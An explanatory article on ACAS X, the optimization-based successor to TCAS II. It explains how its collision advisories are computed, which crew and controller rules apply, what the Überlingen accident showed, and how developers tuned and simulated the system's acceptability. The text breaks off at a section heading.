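# Pilot and controller acceptance of ACAS X, the collision-avoidance system whose advisories are computed by optimization

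## What collision advisories ask of pilots and controllers

An airborne collision avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft and, when a collision threatens, tells the pilots how to avoid it. Airliners carry one called TCAS II (Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System), and engineers have developed a family of systems called ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X) to succeed it. ACAS X has familiar displays and mostly the same spoken commands to climb, descend or level off. People wrote the rules of TCAS II by hand, whereas the commands of ACAS X come from tables that a computer filled in beforehand, using an optimization that weighs the risk of collision against disruption to the flight. Responding to a command is demanding for pilots and air traffic controllers, and whether they accept commands computed this way depends partly on those demands.

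EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from Europe's intergovernmental air traffic organisation, describes collision avoidance as the last of three safety layers. Planners design routes and limit traffic so that conflicts are rare, controllers separate the aircraft that still converge, and the onboard system acts when both have failed. The system works without help from the ground by interrogating other aircraft's transponders, radio devices that reply with identity and altitude. This independence makes it useful when a controller has made a mistake, but it also means that a pilot can receive two uncoordinated instructions at once, one from the controller and one from the onboard system.

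Doubts about whether crews would trust a collision-avoidance system are older than TCAS. Manufacturers built prototypes in the late 1960s and early 1970s, after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. The prototypes worked in staged encounters, but engineers concluded that in busy airspace around airports they would raise so many unnecessary alarms that crews would stop trusting them. Two more collisions in California, over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos in 1986, led to a US requirement to carry TCAS II. International rules now require such a system on turbine aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kg or carry more than 19 passengers.

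### One encounter under TCAS II

Suppose that two airliners are flying level at 30,000 ft, head-on, through somebody's error. They close at 900 knots, a quarter of a nautical mile every second. About once a second TCAS II measures the distance to the other aircraft and how fast it is shrinking, and divides one by the other. The result, tau, is the estimated time to the closest point of approach (CPA), the moment at which the two aircraft are nearest to each other. The actual test uses a slightly altered formula:

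tau = (r − D²/r) / closing speed

Here r is the distance between the aircraft and D is a fixed safety distance, 1.1 nautical miles for the more urgent alert at this altitude. The correction hardly matters at long range. When r falls to D, tau is zero at any closing speed, so the formula also covers aircraft that converge slowly.

At 48 seconds before the predicted closest approach, with the aircraft some 12 nautical miles apart, the crew hears "Traffic, traffic". This traffic advisory (TA) points out a nearby aircraft but does not command a manoeuvre. The pilots look for the other aircraft and prepare for a possible manoeuvre. They must not turn, climb or descend in response to the TA, and they do not report it to the controller.

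The resolution advisory (RA), an alert that tells the pilot how to manoeuvre or how not to, comes at 35 seconds and about 9 nautical miles. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the choice of RA in two steps. The logic first projects a standard climb and a standard descent and normally takes whichever gives the greater vertical distance at the CPA, though it is biased against passing through the other aircraft's altitude. It then picks the mildest advisory in that direction that still achieves a required vertical distance, which is 600 ft at this height. If both aircraft carry the system, their units exchange messages by data link so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

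Some RAs are corrective and require a change of flight path, while others are preventive and only forbid certain changes. "Monitor vertical speed", for example, lets the aircraft stay on its path but may forbid a descent. In the head-on case the RA is corrective. The pilot disconnects the autopilot (some Airbus aircraft can fly the manoeuvre automatically) and has 5 seconds to begin a climb of 1,500 ft/min, with an acceleration of a quarter of g. The manoeuvre is gentle, changing the pitch by about 4° at 250 knots and 2° at 500.

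The 5 seconds matter because the projection includes the same delay. A climb at 1,500 ft/min gains 25 ft a second, so a pilot who starts after 5 seconds is roughly 700 ft higher at the closest point of approach, even if the other aircraft does nothing. A pilot who takes 10 seconds gains less than 600 ft, which is less than the logic projected.

The system reassesses the situation every second and may change its command. A strengthening RA requires a higher vertical rate, usually 2,500 ft/min, and a reversal changes a climb into a descent or a descent into a climb. The pilot has only 2.5 seconds to respond to either, and the required acceleration rises to a third of g. A weakening RA, normally "Level off", reduces the required vertical rate once the aircraft are far enough apart vertically. A crossing RA takes the aircraft through the other aircraft's altitude.

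As soon as workload allows, the crew tells the controller "TCAS RA", leaving out the direction because it may change. The controller answers only "Roger". When the aircraft begin to move apart, the crew hears "Clear of conflict", returns to the altitude the controller assigned, and reports that too. Less than a minute passes between the first alert and the closest point of approach.

### Fixed thresholds and unneeded alerts

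The figures in this example hold for altitudes between 20,000 and 42,000 ft. At lower altitudes, where aircraft fly slower and closer together, TCAS II uses shorter times. The RA threshold falls in steps to 15 seconds between 1,000 and 2,350 ft above the ground, and TCAS II issues no RAs below about 1,000 ft. Each step is a compromise between warning early and warning needlessly, and the same numbers apply to every encounter within a step.

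TCAS II issues needless warnings because it assumes the worst case, that the aircraft are on a collision course, and has no information about what the autopilot is set to do. For example, an aircraft may be climbing at 3,000 ft/min towards an assigned level 1,000 ft below another aircraft. When it is 750 ft short of that level, a straight-line projection puts it 35 seconds from the other aircraft's altitude. If the two are also converging horizontally, TCAS II issues an RA, probably "Level off", which the crew was about to do anyway. According to EUROCONTROL, most RAs occur within the last 2,000 ft before a planned level-off.

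Pilots and controllers call these nuisance RAs, meaning that the system worked as designed but nobody needed the advisory. A false RA, by contrast, results from a bad track or a malfunction. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body that sets aviation standards, formally counts an RA as a nuisance unless the aircraft would otherwise have come within 750 ft vertically and, at the same moment, within 2 nautical miles horizontally (1.2 below 10,000 ft). The level-off case meets this definition, but the definition does not quite match what users mean by the word. In the United States, aircraft flying by instruments routinely pass 500 ft above or below others flying by sight. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) attributes 51% of recorded alerts around busy US airports to that procedure. When such aircraft pass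 close enough horizontally, the alert is not a nuisance by ICAO's definition, though to the crews it interrupts a normal flight.

Nobody can reliably tell during an encounter whether a resolution advisory (RA) is needed, because that takes recorded data from both aircraft, examined afterwards. The rules therefore do not make a pilot's compliance depend on whether the RA seems necessary.

### Who must do what

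ICAO's procedures and the European rules of the air both require pilots to respond to an RA immediately, to follow it even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. This applies even when pilots can see another aircraft, because it may not be the one that caused the alert. The exception, which is narrow in practice, is when following the RA would endanger the aircraft. Stall, wind shear and ground proximity warnings take priority over an RA. ICAO's text also preserves the captain's "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict, which is in slight tension with the duty to respond immediately.

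Once a pilot reports a resolution advisory (RA), the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the pilot reports being clear of conflict. The controller is also no longer responsible for separating it from the other aircraft affected once the pilot reports the RA or the aircraft leaves its clearance. That responsibility returns when the controller acknowledges that the aircraft has resumed its clearance, or issues a new one that the crew accepts.

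Controllers normally give the instructions, but during an RA they have to let the aircraft depart from its clearance, even if that clearance was working. The controller may not know about the RA unless the pilot reports it, although some countries send the information to the controller's screen automatically. The radar may not show a reason for the RA either, since in over two-thirds of European RAs the required separation was still intact when the advisory came.

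### Two crews that followed the controller

On 31 January 2001 a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 received an RA to climb just as a controller told it to descend. Its crew descended, but the other aircraft, a DC-10 of the same airline, was also descending, following its own RA. By the time the pilots avoided a collision with late, violent manoeuvres, they could see each other. The aircraft missed by a few metres, according to the aviation news outlet FlightGlobal. The 747's manoeuvre injured 100 people on board. The two aircraft were carrying 677 people in total.

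Seventeen months later the same conflict of instructions ended in a collision. On the night of 1 July 2002 a Tupolev 154 and a Boeing 757 freighter were both at 36,000 ft near Überlingen in southern Germany, under the control of Zurich. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) and its appendices set out the sequence. Both crews received a TA 50 seconds before impact. Seven seconds later the controller, who had noticed the conflict late, told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly, and they began to do so. Then, 36 seconds before impact, the Boeing's crew received an RA to descend and the Tupolev's crew received an RA to climb.

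The Boeing's crew switched off the autopilot within about two seconds and descended. In the Tupolev, one crew member pointed out that their RA was to climb, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, unaware of either RA, repeated the instruction to descend. Thirteen seconds before the collision, the Boeing's crew reported its "TCAS descent". The two aircraft collided at 34,890 ft, killing all 71 people on board.

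The BFU listed the Tupolev's manoeuvre against its RA among the immediate causes, along with the late instruction from the ground. It also found that the rules then in force for using the system were "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". The crew heard a controller urgently repeating an instruction that conflicted with the recorded voice of the RA, and they had no unambiguous rule about which to follow. Their manoeuvre therefore does not necessarily show that they distrusted the system.

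The states involved disagreed on some points. In its statement, printed in the appendices with the *Reconstruction of flightpath*, Russia argued that the crew could not have followed the RA because they were already below the altitude at which the controller had reported the other aircraft. Russia added that the controller had told them the aircraft was to their right when it was to their left. Switzerland pointed to simulations in which the first RAs would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately. Both statements can be true, because the advisory was sound but the information reaching the crew made it look wrong.

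The accidents also exposed a flaw in the logic. The Tupolev and the Boeing carried version 7.0, which would not reverse an RA while two aircraft moving vertically in the same direction stayed within 100 ft of each other's altitude. EUROCONTROL counts eight more such cases over Europe in the five years after Überlingen. The current version, 7.1, detects this situation and reverses the RA of the crew that is complying. It does so only if at least 10 seconds have passed since the first RA and at least 4 seconds remain before the CPA, because pilots need time to respond to each command.

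### Why a successor, and which one

That repair was one of a handful of changes in version 7.1, yet Holland and colleagues report that the version took nearly six years to develop and validate. The rules of TCAS II interact, so a small change can shift the collision risk or the number of alerts in ways that engineers can find only by retesting the whole system. Complaints about needless alerts also continued. Holland and colleagues report that more than 80% of US alerts arise in normal operations.

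The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on a replacement in 2009. In 2012 RTCA, the American body that writes technical standards for aviation equipment, recommended a new system that would be safer, issue fewer unnecessary RAs, be able to use the satellite-derived positions that aircraft now broadcast, and adapt to future kinds of aircraft. ACAS X is the result. The table lists its variants as of April 2025.

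| System | Intended for | Direction of advisories | Technical standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xa | Airliners, as successor to TCAS II | Vertical | First published 2018 |
| ACAS Xo | Special operations such as close parallel approaches; an optional addition to Xa | Vertical | First published 2018 |
| ACAS Xu | Large uncrewed aircraft | Vertical and horizontal | 2020 |
| ACAS sXu | Small uncrewed aircraft | Vertical and horizontal | 2022 |
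| ACAS Xr | Helicopters and other rotorcraft | Vertical and horizontal | In preparation |
| ACAS Xp | Light general aviation aircraft | Vertical | None; a possible future system |

Interest in Xr grew after a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025. FlightGlobal reports that the FAA's programme manager presented a simulation at a hearing on the accident. In the simulation, a prototype of Xr on the helicopter gave a traffic advisory 73 seconds before the collision. Neither TCAS II nor ACAS Xa would have issued an RA so close to the ground.

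Crews moving from TCAS II to ACAS Xa have the same duties as before. They are still expected to follow every RA promptly and report "TCAS RA" on the radio, even though the new logic sometimes alerts at a different moment or gives a different command.

### What "acceptance" can mean

People who write about collision-avoidance systems use "acceptance" to mean at least four things. The most natural meaning is approval, meaning that the pilot or controller finds the advisory reasonable and would want the system on board. Evidence of approval comes from interviews, questionnaires and ratings given after a simulator session.

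Compliance means that the pilot flies the RA in time and at the required rate, which flight recorders and radar can show without interviews. It does not always match approval. A crew may fly an advisory perfectly because the rules require it, then complain about it afterwards. The Tupolev's crew failed to comply, but nothing in the cockpit exchange expresses a low opinion of TCAS; they gave the controller priority.

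Developers use "acceptability" in a third sense, for metrics computed from simulated encounters, such as how often an RA reverses or takes the aircraft through the other's altitude. Holland and colleagues justify these metrics by noting that reversals surprise and may confuse pilots, and that pilots are reluctant to climb towards an aircraft above them. This is plausible, and engineers can work on improving the metrics before any pilot has seen the system. But the simulations represent the pilot by a formula that prescribes a delay and an acceleration. A low reversal rate is evidence that the system avoids something pilots are believed to dislike, which is weaker than evidence that pilots like its advisories.

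Finally, regulators approve equipment by certifying that it meets a published standard. Pilots' and controllers' unions help write those standards, so users have a say in them. Katz and colleagues nonetheless treat "societal and user acceptance" as a separate, less formal matter that depends on explaining the system and fixing problems that arise in service before they erode trust.

The evidence for these four is uneven and comes from different systems. Acceptability in simulation was studied mostly for ACAS Xa, the experiments with pilots mostly tested Xu and Xr, and the record of compliance in airline service is for TCAS II.

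## How ACAS X computes an advisory

Every second, ACAS X calculates a penalty score for each possible action, including giving no advisory, and chooses the action with the lowest score. Collisions carry a large penalty, and the system accounts for the preferences of pilots and controllers by adding small penalties for things they dislike.

### From measurement to advisory

Each second, the airliner version, ACAS Xa, first estimates the other aircraft's position and motion. These estimates are never exact. Some transponders, for example, report altitude only in steps of 100 ft. TCAS II uses a single best estimate, whereas ACAS X keeps a set of possible states, each weighted by its probability. Engineers call this weighted set a belief state.

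For each sample the system consults the logic table, which holds an expected cost for every available action in every state. Five quantities locate an entry:

- tau, which here means the time until the aircraft lose their horizontal separation
- the altitude of the other aircraft relative to one's own
- one's own vertical rate
- the other aircraft's vertical rate
- the current RA, if there is one

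Unlike in TCAS II, no single value of tau triggers an alert, because the cost also depends on the other four quantities.

The table covers only a grid of states. *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2013) describes a development version with 31 relative altitudes between −4,000 and +4,000 ft, 25 values for each aircraft's vertical rate, 41 values of tau from 0 to 40 seconds, and 19 values for the state of the RA, or about 15 million states in all. Neighbouring altitudes are about 270 ft apart on average, so the real situation nearly always falls between grid points and the system has to interpolate. The table therefore stores costs and not simply the best advisory for each state, because the system can interpolate between costs of 0.2 and 0.4 but not usefully between "Climb" and "Descend".

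The system then averages the interpolated costs over the samples, giving more weight to the more probable samples. It adds online costs to these averages to account for circumstances that the table leaves out, such as height above the ground. FAA slides illustrate the last step with costs of 0.8 for no alert, 0.1 for levelling off, 0.9 for descending and 0.2 for climbing. Levelling off has the lowest cost, so the crew hears "Level off".

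A second later the process repeats with new measurements, and the RA on display becomes one of the five quantities. EUROCONTROL notes that ACAS Xa sets no limits on how long an RA lasts and changes it as soon as the logic determines that a change is needed. The system issues a traffic advisory when the same costs used to choose an RA are moving towards one. If several aircraft are close, ACAS X computes the costs for each of them separately, then chooses the action whose worst result against any of them is least bad.

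ACAS Xu has a second table for turns. According to Katz and colleagues, its entries depend on the distance and bearing of the other aircraft, the angle between the two headings, both speeds, the previous advisory and the time until vertical separation is lost. The two tables work independently, so a remote pilot may be advised to turn and to climb at different times or at the same time.

### Solving the problem backwards

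The costs in the table come from a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of sequential decisions under uncertainty. An MDP consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and costs. In ACAS Xa, a state is a combination of the five quantities above, and the actions are issuing one of the available RAs or issuing none. The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state after a given action. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action, not on how the aircraft got there. The state must therefore include the current RA so that the model can distinguish a first climb RA from a reversal.

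The transition probabilities contain the engineers' assumptions about how aircraft fly. In an early research version of the logic, the other aircraft's vertical acceleration varies at random, with a standard deviation of 3 ft/s², or about a tenth of g. Including horizontal movement in the same way would add several more quantities to the state and make the table too large. Because a vertical RA hardly affects horizontal movement, the engineers reduced all of it to tau. The main calculation treats tau as an exact countdown. On board, the system estimates the probability of each value of tau and averages over them.

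For an action a in state s, with k steps left before the possible collision, the expected cost J is

J(k, s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × min J(k − 1, s′, a′)

Here C is the immediate cost of the action and T is the probability that the next state is s′. The sum is over all possible next states, and the minimum is over the actions a′ available in each. This equation, called the Bellman recursion, sets the total cost of an action equal to its immediate cost plus the average cost of acting optimally afterwards.

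When no steps are left, the cost is 1 if the two aircraft are within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically, which counts as a near mid-air collision (NMAC), and 0 otherwise. The computer uses dynamic programming to work backward from these final costs, one step at a time. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, remark that the possible paths through the model outnumber the particles in the universe. But each calculation uses only the costs from one step later, so a desktop computer needed about 10 minutes to fill a table of some 300 MB.

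Because of the minimum in the formula, ACAS X evaluates staying silent now with the option of alerting later included, when the situation may be clearer. TCAS II projects a single future and has no comparable way to weigh alerting now against alerting in a few seconds.

### A toy example

The following example is much simpler than any version of ACAS X. Let h be the difference in altitude between two aircraft, measured in steps. The system has two decisions left about whether to alert. If h is 0 after both decisions, the aircraft collide, which carries a penalty of 1. Each alert carries a penalty of 0.05. Without an alert, h changes by −1, 0 or +1 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. An alert moves the aircraft one step further apart with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves h unchanged.

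The calculation starts with the last decision. At h = 0, not alerting leads to a collision half the time, so its expected cost is 0.50. Alerting has an expected cost of 0.25, made up of 0.05 for the alert itself and 0.20 for the remaining risk of collision. At h = 1, the expected cost is 0.25 without an alert and 0.05 with one, because the alert rules out a collision. At h = 2, the aircraft can no longer collide, so not alerting has no cost. With one decision left, the lowest expected costs at h = 0, 1 and 2 are therefore 0.25, 0.05 and 0.

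For the first decision at h = 0, these numbers go into the recursion:

- Wait: 1/2 × 0.25 + 1/2 × 0.05 = 0.15
- Alert: 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.14

Alerting is slightly cheaper. Now suppose that crews complain about too many alerts and the engineers raise the price of an alert to 0.10. The best costs for the last decision become 0.30, 0.10 and 0, and the first decision changes:

| Cost of an alert | Position | Wait | Alert | Best first action |
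|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | h = 0 | 0.15 | 0.14 | Alert |
| 0.05 | h = 1 | 0.0875 | 0.06 | Alert |
| 0.10 | h = 0 | 0.20 | 0.24 | Wait |
| 0.10 | h = 1 | 0.125 | 0.12 | Alert |

With the higher alert penalty, the system alerts when the aircraft are one step apart but not when they are at the same altitude, where the danger is greater. At the same altitude (h = 0), an alert will be necessary at the second decision in any case. Alerting at the first decision as well reduces the chance of a collision from 10% to 4% but adds one alert, so it is worthwhile only if the penalty per alert is below 0.06. At h = 1, an early alert usually makes a later one unnecessary. It adds only 0.45 alerts on average and reduces the chance of a collision by 5 percentage points, so it is worthwhile up to a penalty of about 0.11.

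Working out that explanation took some effort, and was possible only because the example is so small. The policy follows from the costs and probabilities, but it contains no written reasons for its choices. The stored result for h = 0 is just a pair of numbers, 0.20 and 0.24. An engineer who asks why TCAS II issued an RA can trace it to a threshold or rule that somebody wrote for a purpose. With ACAS X, the engineer can find out which action had the lowest cost, but has to reconstruct why.

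Uncertainty about the state also changes the system's decision. Suppose that, at the higher cost, h is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The average cost is 0.1625 for waiting and 0.18 for alerting, so the system waits. It alerts only if the chance that the aircraft are at the same altitude is below one in nine.

ACAS X behaves in a similar way. In a simplified version of the logic that Kochenderfer and colleagues plotted, two aircraft in level flight at nearly the same altitude get their alert later than aircraft slightly further apart vertically. Another reason to wait, which the toy example leaves out, is that an RA issued too early might have to be reversed, whereas after a few seconds it may be clear which aircraft will pass above the other. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that this delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, so airline crews can hardly be expected to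 work it out for themselves.

### The prices

If alerts had no cost, the calculation would recommend them at the slightest risk. Michael Castle, an engineer working for the FAA, made this point at a safety conference, saying that a system that alerted all the time, well in advance, could in theory keep all aircraft apart (Rosenkrans, *ACAS X*, 2014). The other costs are meant to prevent constant alerting. The table gives the main ones from Asmar and Kochenderfer's 2013 version, on a scale where an NMAC has a cost of 1. Holland and colleagues give the reasons for most of them.

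| Event | Cost | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| NMAC | 1 | Everyone wants to avoid a collision |
| Alert | 0.0025 | Crews and controllers want few interruptions |
| Strengthening | 0.009 | Pilots do not want to be asked for a steeper manoeuvre at short notice |
| Reversal | 0.008 | Pilots find a change of direction surprising and possibly confusing |
| Crossing, when more than 500 ft apart vertically | 0.01 | Pilots are reluctant to fly towards the other aircraft's altitude |
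| Change from the current vertical rate | 0.00003 per unit of change | Pilots want to continue as planned, and controllers want aircraft to stay close to their clearances |
| Corrective RA, when more than 500 ft apart vertically | 0.01 | Crews do not want to manoeuvre when normal spacing exists |
| Corrective RA, when more than 1,000 ft apart vertically | 0.03 | The same, for the wider spacing between aircraft under air traffic control |

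The calculation also includes small rewards, which it treats as negative costs. It gives a tiny reward for each second without an RA, so that an RA ends once it is no longer needed. "Do not climb" and "Do not descend" each carry a reward of 0.0001, which favours them over stronger commands when either would be safe enough.

With a penalty of 0.0025 per alert, and ignoring the other penalties, the optimization allows up to 400 alerts to prevent one NMAC. No pilot or controller ever expressed a preference as a number of alerts per NMAC. The engineers arrived at the penalties through repeated tuning, and the values differ between versions. Castle's 2014 example used 0.01 per alert, which allows up to 100 alerts to prevent one NMAC.

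The optimization takes little account of the controller. The penalty for changing vertical rate helps controllers, because an aircraft that deviates less is less likely to conflict with a third one and makes less work for them. But the five quantities that define a state do not include the aircraft's clearance or anything the controller has just said. ACAS Xa therefore cannot favor an RA because it agrees with the controller's instruction, only because it resembles what the aircraft is already doing.

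### Costs added in flight

Offline costs are those used in the main calculation. During flight, the system adds online costs to account for factors that would otherwise require more variables in the state. For example, including height above the ground at ten values would make the table ten times as large.

Several online costs are infinite, which prohibits the advisories they apply to. The 2013 version issues no RA below about 1,000 ft, and no command to descend at 2,500 ft/min below about 1,500 ft. Each limit has a margin of 100 ft on either side so that an RA does not flicker on and off when an aircraft flies close to the limit. The system also cannot issue an RA in the first 3 seconds after it starts tracking another aircraft, while the estimates settle. When two equipped aircraft meet, an infinite cost stops one from choosing the same direction as the other. These costs are hand-written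 rules, and unlike the rest of the logic, they have reasons that anyone can read.

Other online costs discourage rapid changes to an advisory. For 10 seconds after an RA appears, a reversal costs an extra 0.05 and most other changes an extra 0.025. The table of offline costs therefore understates how strongly the system avoids reversals during this period. It lists a reversal at 0.008, slightly below a strengthening at 0.009, but with the online costs included, a reversal costs about 0.058 and a strengthening about 0.034.

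The online costs also keep ACAS X from being strictly optimal. The main calculation assumes that every future action will be available at its offline cost, but an online cost may later forbid it. Asmar and Kochenderfer expect the coordination rules to cause some inaccuracy in the stored costs for this reason. They accept it because the coordination scheme is simple, has worked for many years in TCAS, and can handle another aircraft that does not follow its RA.

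### Pilots who respond late

Radar recordings show that pilots vary in how soon and how firmly they respond, whereas TCAS II assumes a 5-second delay. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (2011), built this variation into an early research version of the optimized logic. Their modelled pilot has a 1/6 chance of responding at once and the same chance each second after that until he or she responds. The average delay is still 5 seconds, but about 13% of these pilots have not responded after 10. For later RAs, the chance is 1/4 each second and the average delay is 3 seconds. Katz and colleagues report that ACAS X uses a delay model of this type.

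Which RAs pilots receive also depends on what engineers assume a pilot does before responding to a changed RA. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer tried two assumptions: that the pilot follows no RA in the meantime, and that the pilot usually continues with the old one. Under the second assumption, a pilot who should now be climbing may still be descending towards the other aircraft. The optimized logic therefore reverses RAs in a wider range of situations, to leave more time for the change.

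The onboard logic also estimates whether the pilot is responding. Each second it compares the aircraft's measured vertical rate with the rates expected from a pilot who is following the RA and from one who is not, and updates the probability of each by Bayes' rule. If the aircraft stays level after a descend RA, the probability that the pilot is following it falls, which changes how the logic scores the available actions. The logic can therefore adapt to a noncompliant crew without a special rule like the one added to TCAS II in version 7.1 after Überlingen.

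The two researchers ran half a million simulated encounters to test the benefit. The table compares TCAS II version 7.1 with two optimized versions, one for pilots who always respond after the same delay and one for pilots whose delay varies.

| Logic | NMACs per 100,000 encounters, fixed delay | NMACs per 100,000 encounters, varying delay | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized for a fixed delay | 5.8 | 14.0 | 11.5% |
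| Optimized for a varying delay | 5.9 | 7.2 | 12.9% |
| TCAS II version 7.1 | 11.3 | 26.9 | 47.5% |

The logic optimized for a fixed response delay does well only when pilots behave as assumed, and its NMAC rate more than doubles when they do not. Optimizing for a varying delay removes most of this weakness but produces about an eighth more alerts, so prompt pilots receive some alerts meant to help slow ones. Both optimized versions alert far less often than TCAS II, but they strengthen their RAs more often, which pilots may not welcome. The simulations did not include sensor errors.

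The formulas that stood in for pilots in this test leave out a factor important to acceptance, whether the RA makes sense to the pilot. A modelled pilot follows a climb towards an aircraft above as readily as a climb away from one below, and every modelled pilot eventually responds. Londner and Moss, in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, similarly criticize the response models used in simulations, which can underestimate the risk of collision because they ignore the geometry of the encounter and the behaviour of the alerts. If crews hesitate over RAs they find strange, the logic table's costs for those RAs are too low. The reversal and crossing costs discourage such RAs, but they do not correct the assumption that pilots will follow them.

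*Robustness of optimized collision avoidance logic to modeling errors* (2010), which predates the ACAS X standards, raised the possibility that the probabilistic model behind the logic does not represent the real world adequately. An optimized policy is the best one for its model, so its performance in service depends on how well the model describes real aircraft and crews.

### The same inputs, the same advisory

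ACAS X uses probabilities to calculate its advisories, but like TCAS II it is deterministic, meaning that the same sequence of measurements always produces the same advisory. Asmar and Kochenderfer specify a fixed order of preference for actions with equal costs, so that each state has exactly one best action.

ACAS X does not learn in flight. Its table changes only when someone uploads a new one, so a crew that ignores an RA does not affect the RAs it receives in later encounters. During an encounter, the system updates its estimate of whether the pilot is responding, but it resets that estimate for the next one. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a web page from a computing centre in Massachusetts, describes the family as using "machine learning". That term could describe the development work, in which computers optimized the logic against models built partly from radar data, but it could mislead pilots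 into thinking that the onboard system adapts with experience.

Kochenderfer and colleagues point out that authorities can standardize and certify a fixed table, and that manufacturers can install an update without changing any code. But the table is difficult to examine. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, count 29,212,664 regions between its grid points. They consider a direct proof of its safety infeasible because it would involve checking at least half a trillion cases. Instead, they prove under what conditions an advisory keeps two aircraft apart, so that engineers can compare the system's choices with those conditions. Other researchers have proposed replacing the large table of ACAS Xu with compact neural networks, but verifying those networks is a separate problem.

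Asmar and Kochenderfer call the table "not directly informative to a human" and plot the resulting advisories instead. In one plot, two aircraft fly level and head-on, and only one is equipped. In this encounter, ACAS X alerts about 5 seconds later than TCAS II and otherwise gives much the same advisories. Such plots help engineers see whether the logic is sensible, but each covers only a small part of the table because most of the five quantities are held fixed or follow a set flight path.

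Crews may also be unable to predict the system's advisories, even though it is deterministic, because the differences in cost can be very small. In one encounter simulated by Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, their research version issued a descend RA at a cost of 0.044, compared with 0.046 for no advisory and 0.055 for a climb. The margin over no advisory was equivalent to a 0.2% chance of an NMAC. With the descend RA, the aircraft passed 441 ft apart vertically, whereas TCAS II alerted 6 seconds later and did not prevent an NMAC. The crew would have heard only "Descend, descend", although an investigator could recover the three costs after the flight and show exactly why the system chose that RA.

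## Acceptability measured in computer simulation

Resolution advisories (RAs) are so rare in airline service that developers used fast-time simulation to find out how ACAS X behaves. A computer runs the flight paths of two aircraft, from about a minute before the closest point of approach (CPA) to a few seconds after it, once with TCAS II and once with ACAS X. When a system issues an RA, a formula that models the pilot's response changes the flight path. After thousands or millions of encounters, the developers can count how often each system alerts, reverses an RA or fails to prevent a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

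An American team used computer simulation to measure the acceptability of ACAS Xa up to 2013, while the costs used to optimize its logic were still changing. EUROCONTROL did the same in 2022 for a revised version of the finished system. Both studies found far fewer alerts than with TCAS II, but also some things that pilots might like less.

### Nine rounds of tuning

Holland and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory describe fifteen months of tuning before a test flight planned for August 2013. In each of nine rounds, the team computed a new logic table, simulated it, listed where it fell short and changed the penalties in the optimization. They aimed to match or beat TCAS II on every metric.

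The metrics fell into three groups. The safety metric was the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. The team estimated it from millions of artificial encounters generated from nine months of US radar data. "Operational suitability" covered the number of alerts in normal traffic and how much each alert would change an aircraft's vertical rate. "Pilot acceptability" covered reversals, crossings, and the timing, length and order of advisories.

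To assess suitability and acceptability, the team mostly used recordings of more than 100,000 real encounters around 21 busy US terminal areas. The recordings reflect real procedures and flying, but the FAA had collected them by monitoring TCAS II alerts, which biases the comparison. If ACAS X tended to alert needlessly where TCAS II does not, the data would contain few such cases. The team partly filled this gap by also simulating specific procedures, such as close parallel approaches.

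The first version of ACAS X was already much safer than TCAS II and alerted less often, but its advisories were erratic. It reversed nearly five times as often as TCAS II, and in one encounter it issued ten reversals in 21 seconds without resolving the conflict. It also issued 54% more crossing resolution advisories than TCAS II and later reversed many of them. It probably reversed so often because the penalty for reversing was too low. With almost no penalty, a small shift in the estimated position of the other aircraft is enough to make the opposite advisory optimal.

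The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal in the same encounter infinite, which ruled out repeated reversals. They also tuned the logic to advise crossing the other aircraft's altitude only when the two were closing fast vertically and a crossing might be the safest option. This change reduced reversals too, because abandoned crossings had caused many of them.

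The first three versions also issued more commands to climb or descend than TCAS II, even though they alerted less overall. These commands disturb a flight most. The team raised the general penalty for alerting and added the penalty for changing the current vertical rate. In the remaining six rounds, "Level off" and "Monitor vertical speed" replaced many of the commands to climb or descend.

As part of this work, the team inspected hundreds of single encounters by hand. When they found an undesirable pattern, they described it in general terms and had the computer count how often it occurred across the whole set. They accepted a reversal only if the other aircraft had manoeuvred after the first RA and made that RA unsafe. Otherwise, they reasoned, the system should have chosen a better first RA. They also used a flight simulator to check whether the timing and length of alerts fitted a pilot's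 other tasks.

The table gives the final results. The paper's text and its summary table disagree in places, so both figures appear where they differ.

| Metric | Change from TCAS II, summary table | Change from TCAS II, text |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | −59% | −59% |
| All alerts | −59% | −50% |
| Climb and descend alerts | −28% | −28% |
| Alerts when aircraft pass 500 ft apart vertically | −67% | −67% |
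| Alerts when an aircraft levels off 1,000 ft from another | −71% | −55% |
| Reversals | −65% | −68% |
| Crossings | −53% | −53% |
| Strengthenings | +6% | +6% |

The paper's abstract also gives 59% for all alerts. None of the disagreements changes the direction of a result.

Strengthenings rose because ACAS X starts with the mildest RA that it calculates will be enough and strengthens it if the aircraft keep converging. TCAS II often starts with a climb or descent and relaxes it later. In the recorded encounters, TCAS II weakened a climb or descent to "Level off" more than 9,200 times, while ACAS X did so 14 times. A crew used to TCAS II would therefore notice that ACAS X is more likely to strengthen an RA than to weaken it. Holland and colleagues regard the 6% as slight, but they do not report asking pilots which pattern they prefer.

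### Fewer alerts, but which ones remain?

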